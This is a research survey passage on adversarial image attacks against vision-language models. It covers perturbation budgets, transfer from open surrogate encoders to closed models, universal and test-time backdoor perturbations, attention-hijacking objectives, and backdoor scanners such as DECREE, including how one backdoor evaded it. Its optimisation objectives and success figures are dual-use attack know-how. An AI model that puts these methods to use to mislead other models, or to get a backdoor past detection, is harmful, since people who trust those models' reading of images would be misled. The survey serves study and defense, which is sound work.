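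A simpler response is a region-weighted budget, which can allow less change on sky and walls than on grass and hair. *MASAN* (2025) instead uses gradients to find the pixels that matter most to the attack and concentrates the changes there. Across BLIP2, LLaVA, OpenFlamingo and MiniGPT-4, it reports an average of 5% higher attack success with a perturbation 30% smaller than those of earlier methods. A smaller perturbation should usually be harder to see, but the pixels that matter most to a model may lie on a smooth face or a plain sign, where people notice changes easily. To claim that the attack is stealthier, researchers would need to test it on viewers or at least weight the changes by texture.

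### What models notice

A just noticeable difference is the smallest change that an observer can detect. After measuring it for people, Chen and colleagues measured it for 20 vision-language models. They gave each model an original and a distorted copy and asked whether it saw a noticeable difference of the given kind, such as in contrast. The distortion rose in steps, and the threshold was the first level at which the model said yes and kept saying yes at the next two levels. The maximum level was 100 for JPEG compression and 50 for the other distortions:

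| Distortion | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 2.24 | 7.76 | 8.69 |
| Contrast | 3.42 | 14.96 | 15.57 |
| Brightness | 8.91 | 20.26 | 19.66 |
| JPEG compression | 52.68 | 41.28 | 44.38 |

People detected noise at an average PSNR of 41.2 dB, while GPT-4o detected it only at 30.6 dB, a change of about 7.6 levels. Both models matched people on blur and reported JPEG compression at milder levels than people did. The comparison somewhat favours people, because they watched for flicker while the models received two separate images. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have lower thresholds.

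A model can fail to detect noise that people see, yet still fail because of a perturbation that people don't notice. Random changes mostly cancel out, while an attacker chooses changes that add up. Answering a question about two images also requires the model to put a difference into words, but a perturbation can change an answer without the model describing any difference.

A model's threshold for reporting random noise is a poor guide to the budget an attacker needs. The three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL that Chen and colleagues tested first reported random noise at between about 13 and 28 levels. Yet the attack by Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues changed nearly every word of a Qwen2.5-VL model's replies with a budget of at most about 1.3 levels. Chen and colleagues write that no change below a model's threshold will affect its response, which may hold for the distortions they tested but doesn't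 hold for adversarial ones. Researchers also shouldn't use such models in place of human viewers to check whether a perturbation is visible, since the models could miss noise that people would notice.

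## Why attacks on closed models need larger budgets

An attacker with full access to OpenFlamingo could make it produce a chosen four-word sentence every time at 4/255. Attacks at 4/255 usually fail against most closed models, so researchers allow 8/255 or 16/255 instead. These attacks need a larger budget because the attacker has to find the perturbation on open models, and part of it affects only those models.

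### How a perturbation transfers

In a typical targeted attack, the attacker picks a target image whose content the closed model should report, and a few open vision encoders to serve as surrogates. The search alters the original image x so that each surrogate's vector for it moves towards the same surrogate's vector for the target:

**maximise the average of cos(fⱼ(x + δ), fⱼ(x_target)) over the surrogates fⱼ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε**

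The attacker searches for the perturbation using only the surrogates, then submits the finished image to the closed model with an ordinary request, such as "Describe this image." The attack works to the extent that the closed model's encoder responds to the same patterns as the surrogates. Some overlap is likely, because developers train their encoders on similar photographs and captions.

The earlier estimate of how many moves a search has to get right also shows how much extra budget this takes. Suppose again that the closed model's gradient is even, and that a share q of the directions that suit the surrogates also suits the closed model. An attack that needs a budget of ε_min with full access then needs

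**ε = ε_min / (2q − 1)**

when it has to transfer. If 60% of the directions are right, the attacker needs five times the budget. If 53% are right, an attack that works at 1/255 with full access needs about 17/255. At 50% the surrogates are no better than a coin toss, and no budget is large enough.

Even on the same encoder, much of a gradient can be specific to one view of the image. Zhao and colleagues computed gradients for pairs of overlapping crops from one image. When the overlap was less than 80% of the total area the two crops covered, the cosine similarity of their gradients was below 0.1. This is probably because transformer encoders divide an image into patches on a fixed grid, so shifting the crop by a few pixels changes which pixels fall in each patch. A perturbation that helps the attack at only one grid position is unlikely to help on a closed model, which may resize or tile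 the image differently.

A search can overfit to its surrogate models. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents M-Attack, a transfer attack built around random crops. Leaving out the crops and matching the whole image to the whole target produced the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success rate on closed models.

### What ensembles and random crops do

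An attacker who uses several surrogate encoders averages their gradients. This preserves the part the gradients share, while the parts specific to each encoder tend to cancel. Suppose each gradient consists of a shared part and a specific part three times as long, and the specific parts point in unrelated directions. The gradient of one encoder then has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with the shared direction. Averaging three encoders raises this to 0.5, and averaging ten raises it to 0.73. To move as far along the shared direction as a step taken directly along it, the attacker would need 3.2 times the L2 budget with one encoder, 2.0 times with three and 1.4 times with ten.

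Yuan and colleagues' FRA-Attack normally uses three CLIP encoders as surrogates. At a budget of 16/255, using only one cut average success on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash from about 60% to 14%. Halving the budget to 8/255 while keeping all three encoders reduced success less, to 28%.

How much each surrogate encoder contributes depends on the closed model. Li and colleagues also used three encoders, and removing one of them lowered M-Attack's success rate from 26% to 3% on Claude 3.5 but only from 95% to 91% on GPT-4o. Removing a different one lowered it by 29 points on GPT-4o and 9 on Claude 3.5. Part of a perturbation that works against one closed model may therefore be useless against another.

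Averaging cannot remove patterns that affect all the surrogates but not the closed model. This is a risk when every surrogate is a version of CLIP. Zhao and colleagues added two non-CLIP models to their four CLIP encoders, and attack success on three OpenAI models from the GPT-6 family rose by 7 to 14 points.

Random crops apply the same idea to position and scale. At each step, the attacker enlarges a random part of the altered image to full size and computes the gradient on that, so the perturbation has to work in many positions. M-Attack uses one crop per step. Its successor, M-Attack-V2, which Zhao and colleagues designed, averages ten. They treat each crop's gradient as a common direction plus a crop-specific error with variance σ², and show that averaging K crops leaves a variance of at most

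**σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K)·ρσ²**

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors. If the errors are unrelated, ten crops reduce their typical size to 32% of the original. With a correlation of 0.1, ten crops reduce it only to 44%, and no number of crops is sure to bring it below 32%. In practice, the gradient similarity between consecutive steps rose from almost zero to around 0.2, so most of the gradient still changed from one step to the next.

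Yuan and colleagues attribute much of the surrogate-specific part to fine patterns, so they filter the gradient before each step to weaken them. Their evidence is mixed. Across six models, success was 62.8% without the filter, 69.0% at the best strength and 53.5% at the strongest, so some fine patterns must transfer. In a larger test with 1,000 image pairs, removing the filter lowered average success on three closed models only from 57.4% to 54.9%, and raised success on Gemini 3 Flash.

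### Budget compared with steps

Yuan and colleagues also varied the budget and the number of steps separately on 100 image pairs. The success rates are averages over GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. An attack counts as successful if the judge rates the similarity to the target's description above 0.5.

| Budget, with 300 steps | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 4.0% | 28.3% | 60.0% | 80.0% |

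| Steps, at 16/255 | 50 | 100 | 300 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 29.0% | 48.7% | 60.0% | 62.3% |

Halving the budget from 16/255 to 8/255 lowered the success rate about as much as cutting the steps from 300 to 50. Up to a point, an attacker can therefore make up for having few steps with a larger budget. Adding steps is less effective at making up for a small budget. Going from 300 to 500 steps raised the success rate by 2.3 percentage points, or seven more successes in 300 attempts, which is within the two to three points of variation Yuan and colleagues found between repeated runs. Doubling the budget to 32/255 raised it by 20 points.

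Each step was 1/255, so even a 50-step search could reach the limit in 16 steps and use the other 34 for corrections. The short searches therefore had enough steps to reach the limit and failed for another reason.

Extra optimization steps helped much more when the attacker had full access to the model. The success rate of Schlarmann and Hein's targeted attack at 1/255 rose from 56% after 500 steps to 83% after 5,000. With full access, the attacker measures the loss on the target model itself, so every improvement applies to that model. In a transfer attack, later improvements may come from fitting the surrogates more closely, and only a larger budget leaves room for more of the patterns that the models share.

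The few successes at 4/255 are probably real. Four older attacks never met the same threshold on any of these three closed models, even at 16/255, so the judge seldom passes an image by accident. The average combines very different results for the three models. At 16/255, the attack succeeded on 43% of pairs for GPT-5.4, 55% for Gemini 3 Flash and 82% for Claude Opus 4.6.

### M-Attack and its successor

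M-Attack shows the same dependence on the budget, under a more lenient threshold of 0.3. Li and colleagues tested it on 100 image pairs in 2025:

| Model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 82% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 11% | 46% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 | 1% | 5% | 29% |

These rates depend partly on the threshold. On a larger set of 1,000 images at 16/255, M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 86.8% at a threshold of 0.3 and 61.4% at 0.5.

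Zhao and colleagues ran M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 on newer models, again with a threshold of 0.3:

| Model | M-Attack, 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | M-Attack-V2, 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 23% | 40% | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8% | 18% | 40% | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6% | 12% | 24% | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% | 47% | 88% | 20% | 69% | 94% |
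| Grok 4.7 | 24% | 75% | 95% | 57% | 98% | 100% |

On every model except Gemini 3.8 Flash, M-Attack-V2 did at least as well at 8/255 as M-Attack did at 16/255. For these models, switching to M-Attack-V2 helped about as much as doubling the budget. M-Attack-V2 also uses more of its budget than M-Attack does, so some of its advantage at equal ε comes from larger pixel changes. But larger changes can't explain its results at half the budget, because its average change there was about 5.9 levels, compared with 7.9 for M-Attack at 16/255.

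A larger budget doesn't help an attack that doesn't transfer. AttackVLM, an older method that matches whole images on a single encoder, succeeded on 2%, 1% and 2% of pairs against GPT-6 Astra at the three budgets. The formula predicts this when q is close to 50%.

The exact figures for M-Attack-V2 are less certain than they appear in the table. In their main comparison, also at 16/255, Zhao and colleagues report success rates of 60% for GPT-6 Astra, 61% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 76% for GPT-6 Luna. Luna's rate differs from the one in the table by 18 points, which is more than chance would usually produce with 100 pairs, so the settings or the scoring probably differed between the runs. With 1,000 pairs, the rates for the three models were 53%, 52% and 61%.

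Newer models are not always harder to attack. The next table combines M-Attack's results at 16/255 from Li and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues, all with a threshold of 0.3:

| Developer | Success rate of M-Attack, from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 95%, GPT-5 98%, GPT-5.4 55.4%, GPT-6 Astra 40% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 78%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 80.6%, Gemini 3 Flash 67.2%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 88% |
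| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 29%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 37%, Claude Opus 4.6 80.5%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 85% |

Attack success fell by more than half on OpenAI's models, rose to nearly three times its starting level on Anthropic's, and showed no clear trend on Google's. The three groups used different image pairs and judges, but that alone probably doesn't explain differences of 50 points. Anthropic's newer encoders may respond to more of the patterns that CLIP does, and OpenAI's to fewer, but neither company has published enough about its encoders to check. Whatever the cause, the budget an attack needs on one closed model is a poor predictor of the budget it needs on another.

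### A confusion attack that did not transfer at 2.5/255

Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025), in *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, tried to make models incoherent instead of making them report a chosen target. Their search raises the entropy of the model's next token, −Σ p·log p, where p is the probability of each candidate token. Entropy is low when the model strongly favours one token and high when many are about equally likely. They altered a screenshot of a website and divided the resulting entropy by that of the unaltered screenshot or one with random noise, whichever was higher, so a ratio of 1 means that the attack added nothing.

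| Budget | Open models used in the search | Open models from another family |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (about 2.5/255) | 2.30 | 1.13 |
| 1.0 (no limit) | 5.08 | 1.65 |

These are the averages at the best search settings. At a budget of 0.01, the attack more than doubled the entropy when it had full access to the model, but barely raised it on models outside the search. All seven closed models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0, described the website correctly at this budget. With no limit on the perturbation, GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, o3 and Nova Pro described scenes that were not there, such as a football match, while Gemini 3.0 recognised the picture as noise.

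Hoscilowicz and Janicki tested no budget between 0.01 and 1.0, so their results don't show where transfer begins. Besides the small budget, two other likely reasons for the failure are that their search ran for just 50 steps and that it targeted word probabilities, which depend on each surrogate's language model as well as its encoder. An attack that targets only the encoder's vectors depends on fewer parts specific to the surrogate.

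### Misidentifying people at 8/255

A basic search can find perturbations that transfer at 8/255. In their study of people who trust a model's reading of a picture, Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich ran ordinary PGD on a set of public CLIP models for 15,000 steps, with random changes to the image at each step. They chose a simple method to show the least an attacker could achieve.

For their largest recognition test, they took photographs of ten public figures and altered each one towards each of the other nine, producing 90 images. They then asked four models who was in each one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were excluded because they declined to identify people.

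| Model | Failed to name the real person | Named the intended person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 22.2% |

Untargeted success was much higher than targeted success, as it was with full access. A perturbation that only partly works on the closed model can still prevent it from recognising the real person without making it identify them as the intended one. Some untargeted errors may be unrelated to the attack, since a model can also fail to recognise an unaltered photograph.

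Targeted success was close to zero on all four models at 4/255, and it was considerably higher at 16/255 than at 8/255. Extra steps helped mainly during the first 10,000. After that, success on Gemini 3.1 Pro fell slightly, which is consistent with a long search adapting to its surrogates. Success was also higher when the source and target were of the same gender, so the required budget probably depends on how similar they already are. With only ten people, differences in pose and lighting could explain part of the gender difference.

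The same 4/255 was enough for an easier goal, changing which of two products a model recommends. Zhang and colleagues showed six models two smartwatches and asked for a recommendation. All six preferred the same watch until its image was altered towards a toy watch made of candy, after which most chose the other. The attack only had to make one watch look worse than the other, without making the models recognise any particular object. The test used only one pair of images.

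Images with prominent text needed the largest budgets. For photographs of product packaging, Zhang and colleagues raised the budget to 32/255, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still recognised one of the packages. They suggest that the models' ability to read text interferes with the attack. The high contrast of printed text supports this explanation. A budget of 32/255 can erase a pattern with a contrast of up to 64 levels, but black print on a white box has a contrast of around 255, so the words stay legible to both people and models. With screenshots of news articles, altering only the photograph failed on every model. Altering the whole screenshot could work, unless the question directed the model to the text.

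Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are "not fully imperceptible". Even at 4/255 and 8/255, the search tends to leave visible features, especially in high-resolution images, and they suspect that strong transfer requires larger patterns. They argue that an attack can still do harm if only some viewers miss the change. This argument weakens the observer constraint in their own definition of success, since viewers in Zhao and colleagues' study missed most changes of this size but noticed a substantial minority.

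### Does the perturbation draw a faint picture of the target?

If a transferable perturbation contains visible features of the target, a model that reports the target may be partly right. For example, if an attacker lightly draws a dog over a photograph of a bus, the image now contains a dog. Under the contrast rule, a budget of 16/255 allows a shape 32 levels lighter or darker than its surroundings, which is an eighth of the full range and easy to see against a clear sky, and a budget of 32/255 allows twice that contrast.

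Several observations fit this objection. Li and colleagues found that the perturbations from older, unsuccessful attacks looked like nearly uniform noise. Zhao and colleagues found clearer target-like shapes in M-Attack-V2's successes than in its failures. Zhang and colleagues started one search from random pixels instead of a photograph and adjusted them to match a short text about a public figure. The resulting image contained a recognisable figure and fragments of the words. But that search had no photograph to preserve, so it could change the pixels much more than a search limited to 8/255.

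The scoring can also count partly right answers as successes. Li et al. and Yuan et al. both tell the judge not to lower the rating for extra information that doesn't contradict the target's description, so a reply that mentions both the bus and the dog could pass. Rating each reply against the original image as well would show how often this happens.

Another test by Zhang and colleagues has a related problem. They altered photographs of eight well-documented historical events towards the words "fake news" and asked six models whether the events were real. The models called the events fake in 37.5% to 100% of replies. A model that says such an image looks altered is correct, even if it wrongly calls the event fake. Altering the photographs by the same amount towards an unrelated phrase would show how much of the effect comes from the noise alone.

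Much of the attack seems to depend on detail too fine to form a picture that a person would recognise, so the objection doesn't explain everything. If the models were only recognising a faint drawing, slight blurring should leave most of the effect intact. When Yuan and colleagues applied a very light blur to their altered images, success fell from 43% to 3% on GPT-5.4, from 55% to 22% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 82% to 29% on Claude Opus 4.6. By calculation, this blur keeps about 94% of the contrast in stripes that repeat every eight pixels but only a third of the contrast in a checkerboard of single pixels. JPEG compression and mild cropping had little effect or even raised success. The successes that survived the blur could still come from larger shapes.

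A model that saw both pictures should still report the obvious one, but in the test with public figures, the models failed to name the real person in at least 84% of cases. Zhang and colleagues also showed three models a generated portrait of a woman next to a copy altered towards a portrait of a man. The models described two different people. They correctly identified the manipulated image when asked, so they could detect the noise but did not allow for it when describing the person.

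The objection is weakest at small budgets. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 57% of pairs for Grok 4.7 at 4/255, where anything the perturbation draws has a contrast of at most eight levels. At 16/255 and 32/255, a faint picture could explain some of the successes. Reports at those budgets would be more convincing if people who hadn't seen the originals had also described the altered images.

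## Triggers that must work on many images or questions

Most of the attacks so far alter one photograph at a time and test it with one question. An attacker who can't foresee which photograph a camera will take, or what a user will ask about it, needs a perturbation that works on many inputs. Such a universal perturbation is a single δ that solves

**minimise the average of L(x + δ, q, y) over the images x in X and the questions q in Q, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε**

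where L is the loss on the attacker's chosen reply y. X can hold one image and Q many questions, or the other way round. An untargeted attack maximises the average loss on the correct replies instead.

### The price of sharing

At a given budget, a shared perturbation can't beat separate ones on average, because an attacker making separate ones could always use the shared one for every image. The gap depends on how closely the images' gradients agree. In the linear picture, with gradient entries of equal size, suppose a common pattern matches the best direction for each image at a share a of the pixel values. To have the same effect as a perturbation made for one image, the pattern then needs 1/(2a − 1) times the budget, as with transfer between models.

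If the gradients had nothing in common, the best pattern for 100 images would still achieve about 8% of the full effect on those images, because it could shift each pixel value in the direction that most of their gradients favor. It would do no better than random noise on a new image.

The search also takes longer, since each step has to cover a batch of images or questions. But the attacker only has to run the search once, because the finished perturbation can be added to another photograph without computing any gradients.

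*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) introduced the idea for image classifiers. Its search goes through a set of images one by one. Whenever the current perturbation fails on an image, the search uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that succeeds, adds it, and brings the sum back within the budget. With 10,000 training images and an L∞ budget of 10/255, the resulting perturbation changed the label of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new images, depending on the classifier. These rates count any change of label, even on images the classifier had already mislabeled.

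Their figures also give a rough estimate of how much larger a perturbation must be to work on many images. On the 0–255 scale, the smallest change that fools a classifier on a single image has an L2 norm of about 50. A universal perturbation with a norm of 2,000 changed 85% of labels on one network, while random noise would need a norm of about 20,000 to fool it on a typical image. The universal perturbation is therefore about 40 times larger than the single-image change, but about a tenth the size of the noise.

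A perturbation that works on many images can be that small because different images are vulnerable in similar directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the smallest perturbations for many individual images and found that a space of few dimensions contained most of them. At a norm of 2,000, a random perturbation from a 100-dimensional space of this kind changed the labels of 38% of other images, compared with 10% for a random perturbation across all pixel values. The shared directions also explain why the search for such a perturbation needs few examples. A perturbation computed from only 500 images still changed one network's labels on more than 30% of new images.

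### Whole images, patches and borders

*Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes AnyDoor, an attack that uses a single perturbation for two goals. Whatever the image, the perturbation should make the model give a fixed reply when a question contains a chosen word, and let it answer normally otherwise. Despite the title, the attack does not tamper with the model's training. The search for the perturbation minimises the sum of two losses, one for each goal, over 40 or 80 pairs of images and questions.

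They compared three kinds of limit on LLaVA-1.5. The table shows how often the fixed reply appeared word for word on 200 new pairs, after a search on 80:

| Limit | VQAv2 | SVIT (reasoning questions) | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, 32/255 | 57.5% | 45.0% | 86.5% |
| Whole image, 48/255 | 84.0% | 80.0% | 96.0% |
| Four corner patches, 32 pixels wide | 50.5% | 88.5% | 85.0% |
| Four corner patches, 48 pixels wide | 87.5% | 70.0% | 79.5% |
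| Border, 6 pixels wide | 88.5% | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| Border, 8 pixels wide | 92.0% | 72.5% | 88.5% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that a larger budget does not guarantee a better attack, but in these results that is true only of patches and borders. Raising the whole-image limit from 32/255 to 48/255 increased success on all three datasets, and did so again in the runs with 40 pairs.

The usual argument that a larger budget allows every attack a smaller one does may not apply to patches. If a universal patch replaces the pixels beneath it, a larger patch can't reproduce a smaller one by leaving the extra area unchanged, because the original pixels there differ from image to image. A larger patch also hides more of the image, which makes it harder for the model to answer ordinary questions normally.

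Raising the whole-image limit made the perturbation more reliable when the question contained the chosen word, but it also disrupted the model's replies more when the word was absent. BLEU@4 measures how many word sequences two texts share, and identical texts score 100. For VQAv2 questions without the chosen word, the score between the model's replies to the altered and original images fell from 36.4 to 30.2 when the limit rose from 32/255 to 48/255. It also fell in all the other comparisons.

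Borders did well partly because they allow a large total change. On a 336 × 336 image, a 6-pixel border covers 7% of the pixels, and the perturbation can reach an L2 norm of 154, while a whole-image limit of 32/255 allows at most 73. All these limits allow changes that people would easily see. The 48/255 limit is three times the 16/255 customary in transfer attacks.

### One image, many questions

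By May 2026, much smaller budgets were enough when the image stayed the same and only the question changed. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered each image with full access to the model, using three versions of one question. They then tested it with the same question, five rewordings and five unrelated questions. An attempt counted as a success only if the reply matched the target sentence character for character.

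| Budget | Same question | Reworded | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 92.0% | 84.8% | 73.6% |
| 8/255 | 94.0% | 93.6% | 92.8% |
| 12/255 | 98.0% | 97.6% | 96.0% |
| 16/255 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

Quadrupling the budget added eight points on the original question and 26 on unrelated questions, so the extra budget mainly helped the perturbation work across questions.

These rates come from one model, InternVL-2.5, and one target, a stock apology that a language model readily produces. With five different targets at 16/255, success on unrelated questions was 95.7% on InternVL-2.5 but only 64% to 67% on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and DeepSeek-VL. At 4/255, the success rate on those three models would presumably be lower than the 73.6% in the table.

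An attacker can handle varying questions more easily than varying images. In a model such as LLaVA, the vision encoder processes the image separately from the question, so the altered image produces the same vectors every time. The attacker needs one set of vectors that outweighs whatever the user types. When the image varies, the same perturbation δ produces different vectors each time and has to overcome content that the attacker has never seen. The attacker also cannot fit δ to a particular image's edges and textures.

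The AnyDoor results fit this explanation, since the attack needed a budget of at least 32/255 for success rates of 45% to 87%. The comparison is not clean, because AnyDoor also had to keep ordinary replies unchanged and used a different model and target. A fair test would run the same search on the same model, first over many questions and then over many images.

A perturbation optimized for one question may not work on another. Ordinary PGD at 16/255 on InternVL-2.5 succeeded on 92.8% of the original questions, 34.1% of reworded ones and 3.5% of unrelated ones. Wang and colleagues looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The reply kept drawing mostly on the image tokens when the attack carried over to a new question, but the question's tokens regained their influence when it failed.

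They therefore added a second loss, which penalises the search wherever the average attention on image tokens is less than 1.5 times the average on text tokens:

**penalty = max(0, 1.5 − image attention / text attention)²**

The total is the sum of this over the reply's tokens and 40% of the attention heads, the parts of each layer that compute attention separately. Without it, success on unrelated questions fell from 99.6% to 14.0%.

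The amount of attention can't be the whole explanation, because success on unrelated questions was only 20.0% when the search objective was to move all attention from the text to the image. That objective may have competed too strongly with producing the target sentence. The 1.5 threshold lets the search stop adjusting attention once the image receives more than the text.

Adding questions to the search makes a perturbation more general until the search can no longer find one that works for all of them. With the budget and the number of steps fixed, success on unrelated questions rose from 96.0% with one question to 99.6% with three, then fell to 91.6% with six. Success on the original question also fell, from 100% to 92.0%. The version with three questions took 3.5 times as long per step as PGD.

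None of the attacks in the study transferred well to other models. Targeting an attention pattern inside one language model is a poor way to make a perturbation that works on another.

### Many images and many models

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, searched for a single perturbation that works on any image and on models not used in the search. Like other encoder attacks, theirs lowers the cosine similarity between the vectors for the altered and original images, averaged over many photographs and CLIP encoders. The L∞ budget was 12/255.

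Running every encoder at every step would be expensive, so the search picks a few from a large pool. It favours encoders that the current perturbation has not yet fooled, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. The next table gives the share of the original score that nine unseen CLIP encoders lost on average over eight classification datasets, and the share of the COCO captioning score that two complete models lost:

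| Encoders in the pool | Unseen CLIP encoders | LLaVA-1.5 | BLIP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 9.4% | 18.9% |
| 16 | 69.2% | 21.0% | 44.8% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 24.2% | 52.9% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 29.6% | 64.1% |

On the CLIP encoders, most of the gain came with the first 16. Picking encoders at random from the pool of 16 already gave 66.9%, so the variety of the pool accounts for nearly all of the improvement over a single encoder. Huang and colleagues instead call the rule for picking encoders the main reason for the attack's success.

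The effect on complete models was much weaker. LLaVA-1.5 lost less than a third of its captioning score at 12/255, whereas Malik and colleagues removed 89% of it at 4/255 with full access and a separate perturbation for each image. OpenFlamingo, which according to Huang and colleagues uses the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA-1.5, lost 53.3%, so the damage also depends on the rest of the model. On one question-answering dataset, MiniGPT-4 lost only 4.0%.

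These perturbations also contain visible shapes, often resembling buildings with scraps of lettering, which became clearer as the pool grew. CLIP encoders linked the shapes to unrelated things such as cheese, so the models aren't simply describing what the shapes look like.

The search made one pass over ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images. It used four encoders per step, so it required about as many encoder passes as separate 100-step, single-encoder attacks on 51,000 photographs. Attacking each additional photograph takes almost no computation. Using one encoder per step instead of all 16 cut the time from 8.0 GPU-days to 0.3, with comparable success.

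### Separate budgets for pixels and words

An attacker who controls the prompt as well as the image can perturb both. In a paper at the 2026 AAAI conference, Fang, Fang and Wang, in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, describe an attack called MMAS that searches for one image perturbation δᵥ and one prompt perturbation δₜ, both meant to work on any input:

**minimise the average of L(x + δᵥ, e + δₜ, y), subject to ‖δᵥ‖∞ ≤ εᵥ and ‖δₜ‖₂ ≤ εₜ**

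Here e stands for the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its words inside the model. Changing embeddings instead of words makes the search space continuous. The text limit εₜ was 0.5.

The sum of εᵥ and εₜ has no meaning, because εᵥ limits the largest change to any pixel value, while εₜ limits the total length of a change to the embeddings. The scale of the embeddings is also arbitrary. Multiplying them all by ten and dividing the weights applied to them by ten would leave the model's behavior unchanged, but a text perturbation with a norm of 0.5 would then need a norm of 5 to have the same effect.

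What can be added, for small changes, is the effect on the loss. If gᵥ and gₜ are the gradients for the image and the prompt, the largest shift is about

**εᵥ‖gᵥ‖₁ + εₜ‖gₜ‖₂**

If ‖gᵥ‖₁ is 150 and ‖gₜ‖₂ is 4, an image budget of 8/255 contributes 4.7 and a text budget of 0.5 contributes 2.0. But the gradients differ between models, images and questions, so there is no fixed rate for converting one budget into the other. Researchers have to report both budgets, and ideally the success rate for several pairs, including pairs in which one budget is zero.

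Fang and colleagues tested part of such a grid on LLaVA with generated images. They measured how similar the model's reply was in meaning to the target, averaged over several tasks:

| Attack | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|
| None | 0.424 |
| Prompt only | 0.681 |
| Image only | 0.693 |
| Both, without joint optimisation | 0.793 |
| Both, optimised together | 0.872 |

Attacking both inputs gives the search two perturbation budgets instead of one, so it should do better even if the two perturbations don't reinforce each other. The fairest evidence for joint optimisation is the increase in similarity from 0.793 to 0.872. These similarity scores are not success rates, since unaltered inputs already score 0.424.

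The setup has larger problems. The paper gives the image budget as 8/255 in one place and 16/255 in another, and the length of the search as both 100 iterations and 70,000 queries. It describes the attack as using only queries, but users of a closed model can usually submit only words, not altered embeddings. An extra loss term is meant to align the gradients of the two perturbations, but as printed, the search minimises the square of the product of these gradients, which would push them towards being unrelated. The results suggest that perturbing a second input helps an attacker, but they don't show how much pixel budget it replaces.

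### Searching for planted triggers

Defenders can use the same kind of search to look for the backdoors that some attackers plant during training. Someone who downloads a model doesn't know what pattern to look for, but can search for the smallest one that forces the same output on every image. This is trigger inversion. The usual form has a mask m, with a value from 0 to 1 at each pixel, and a pattern t:

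**minimise ‖m‖₁ over m and t, such that (1 − m)·x + m·t gives the forced output for nearly every clean image x**

An attacker usually fixes the size of the perturbation and looks for the greatest effect. A defender checking for a backdoor instead looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen effect. Every model has some pattern that produces that effect, because a large enough patch can cover the whole picture, so only an unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor.

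Neural Cleanse, a scanner for image classifiers, runs this search once for each label and compares the sizes of the triggers it finds. A trigger's anomaly index is the distance between its size and the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. The scanner flags a label if its trigger is smaller than the median and the index is above 2. For example, if the median size is 100 pixels and the median distance is 10, a 60-pixel trigger has an index of 2.7.

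This comparison needs a list of labels, which an encoder such as CLIP doesn't have. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, planted a backdoor that made an encoder represent triggered images much like a photograph of the digit one. They then trained three classifiers on this same encoder. Neural Cleanse flagged the digit classifier, with an index of 2.18, but not the two whose labels didn't include the digit one, which scored 1.23 and 1.49.

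DECREE scans the encoder directly for the smallest pattern that gives all images nearly the same vector, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99. In one backdoored encoder, the planted trigger raised the similarity between random images from 0.24 to 0.99, while in a clean encoder the same trigger raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29. DECREE divides the size of the pattern it finds by the largest possible size of an image, and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1.

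DECREE caught 330 of 333 encoders with backdoors and wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones. Each scan took 15 to 20 seconds. A flag would still need confirmation in practice, because if one downloaded encoder in a hundred had a backdoor, only about 36% of flagged encoders would have one at these error rates.

An attacker who knows about the test can also try to evade it. Feng and colleagues trained a backdoor that kept triggered images less similar to one another. This raised the score to 0.14, above the threshold, so the backdoor evaded the test, but its success rate on one task fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. DECREE may also miss attacks that trade some reliability for stealth, as well as triggers that cover the whole image.

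Whole-image triggers are hard to find by searching for a small mask, because mask size measures area. A faint pattern of 8/255 over the entire picture is small under the L∞ norm but needs a mask that covers every pixel. A defender could search under the L∞ norm instead, but X-Transfer found universal perturbations on clean encoders. The defender would therefore have to know how small such patterns usually are in clean models before treating one as suspicious.

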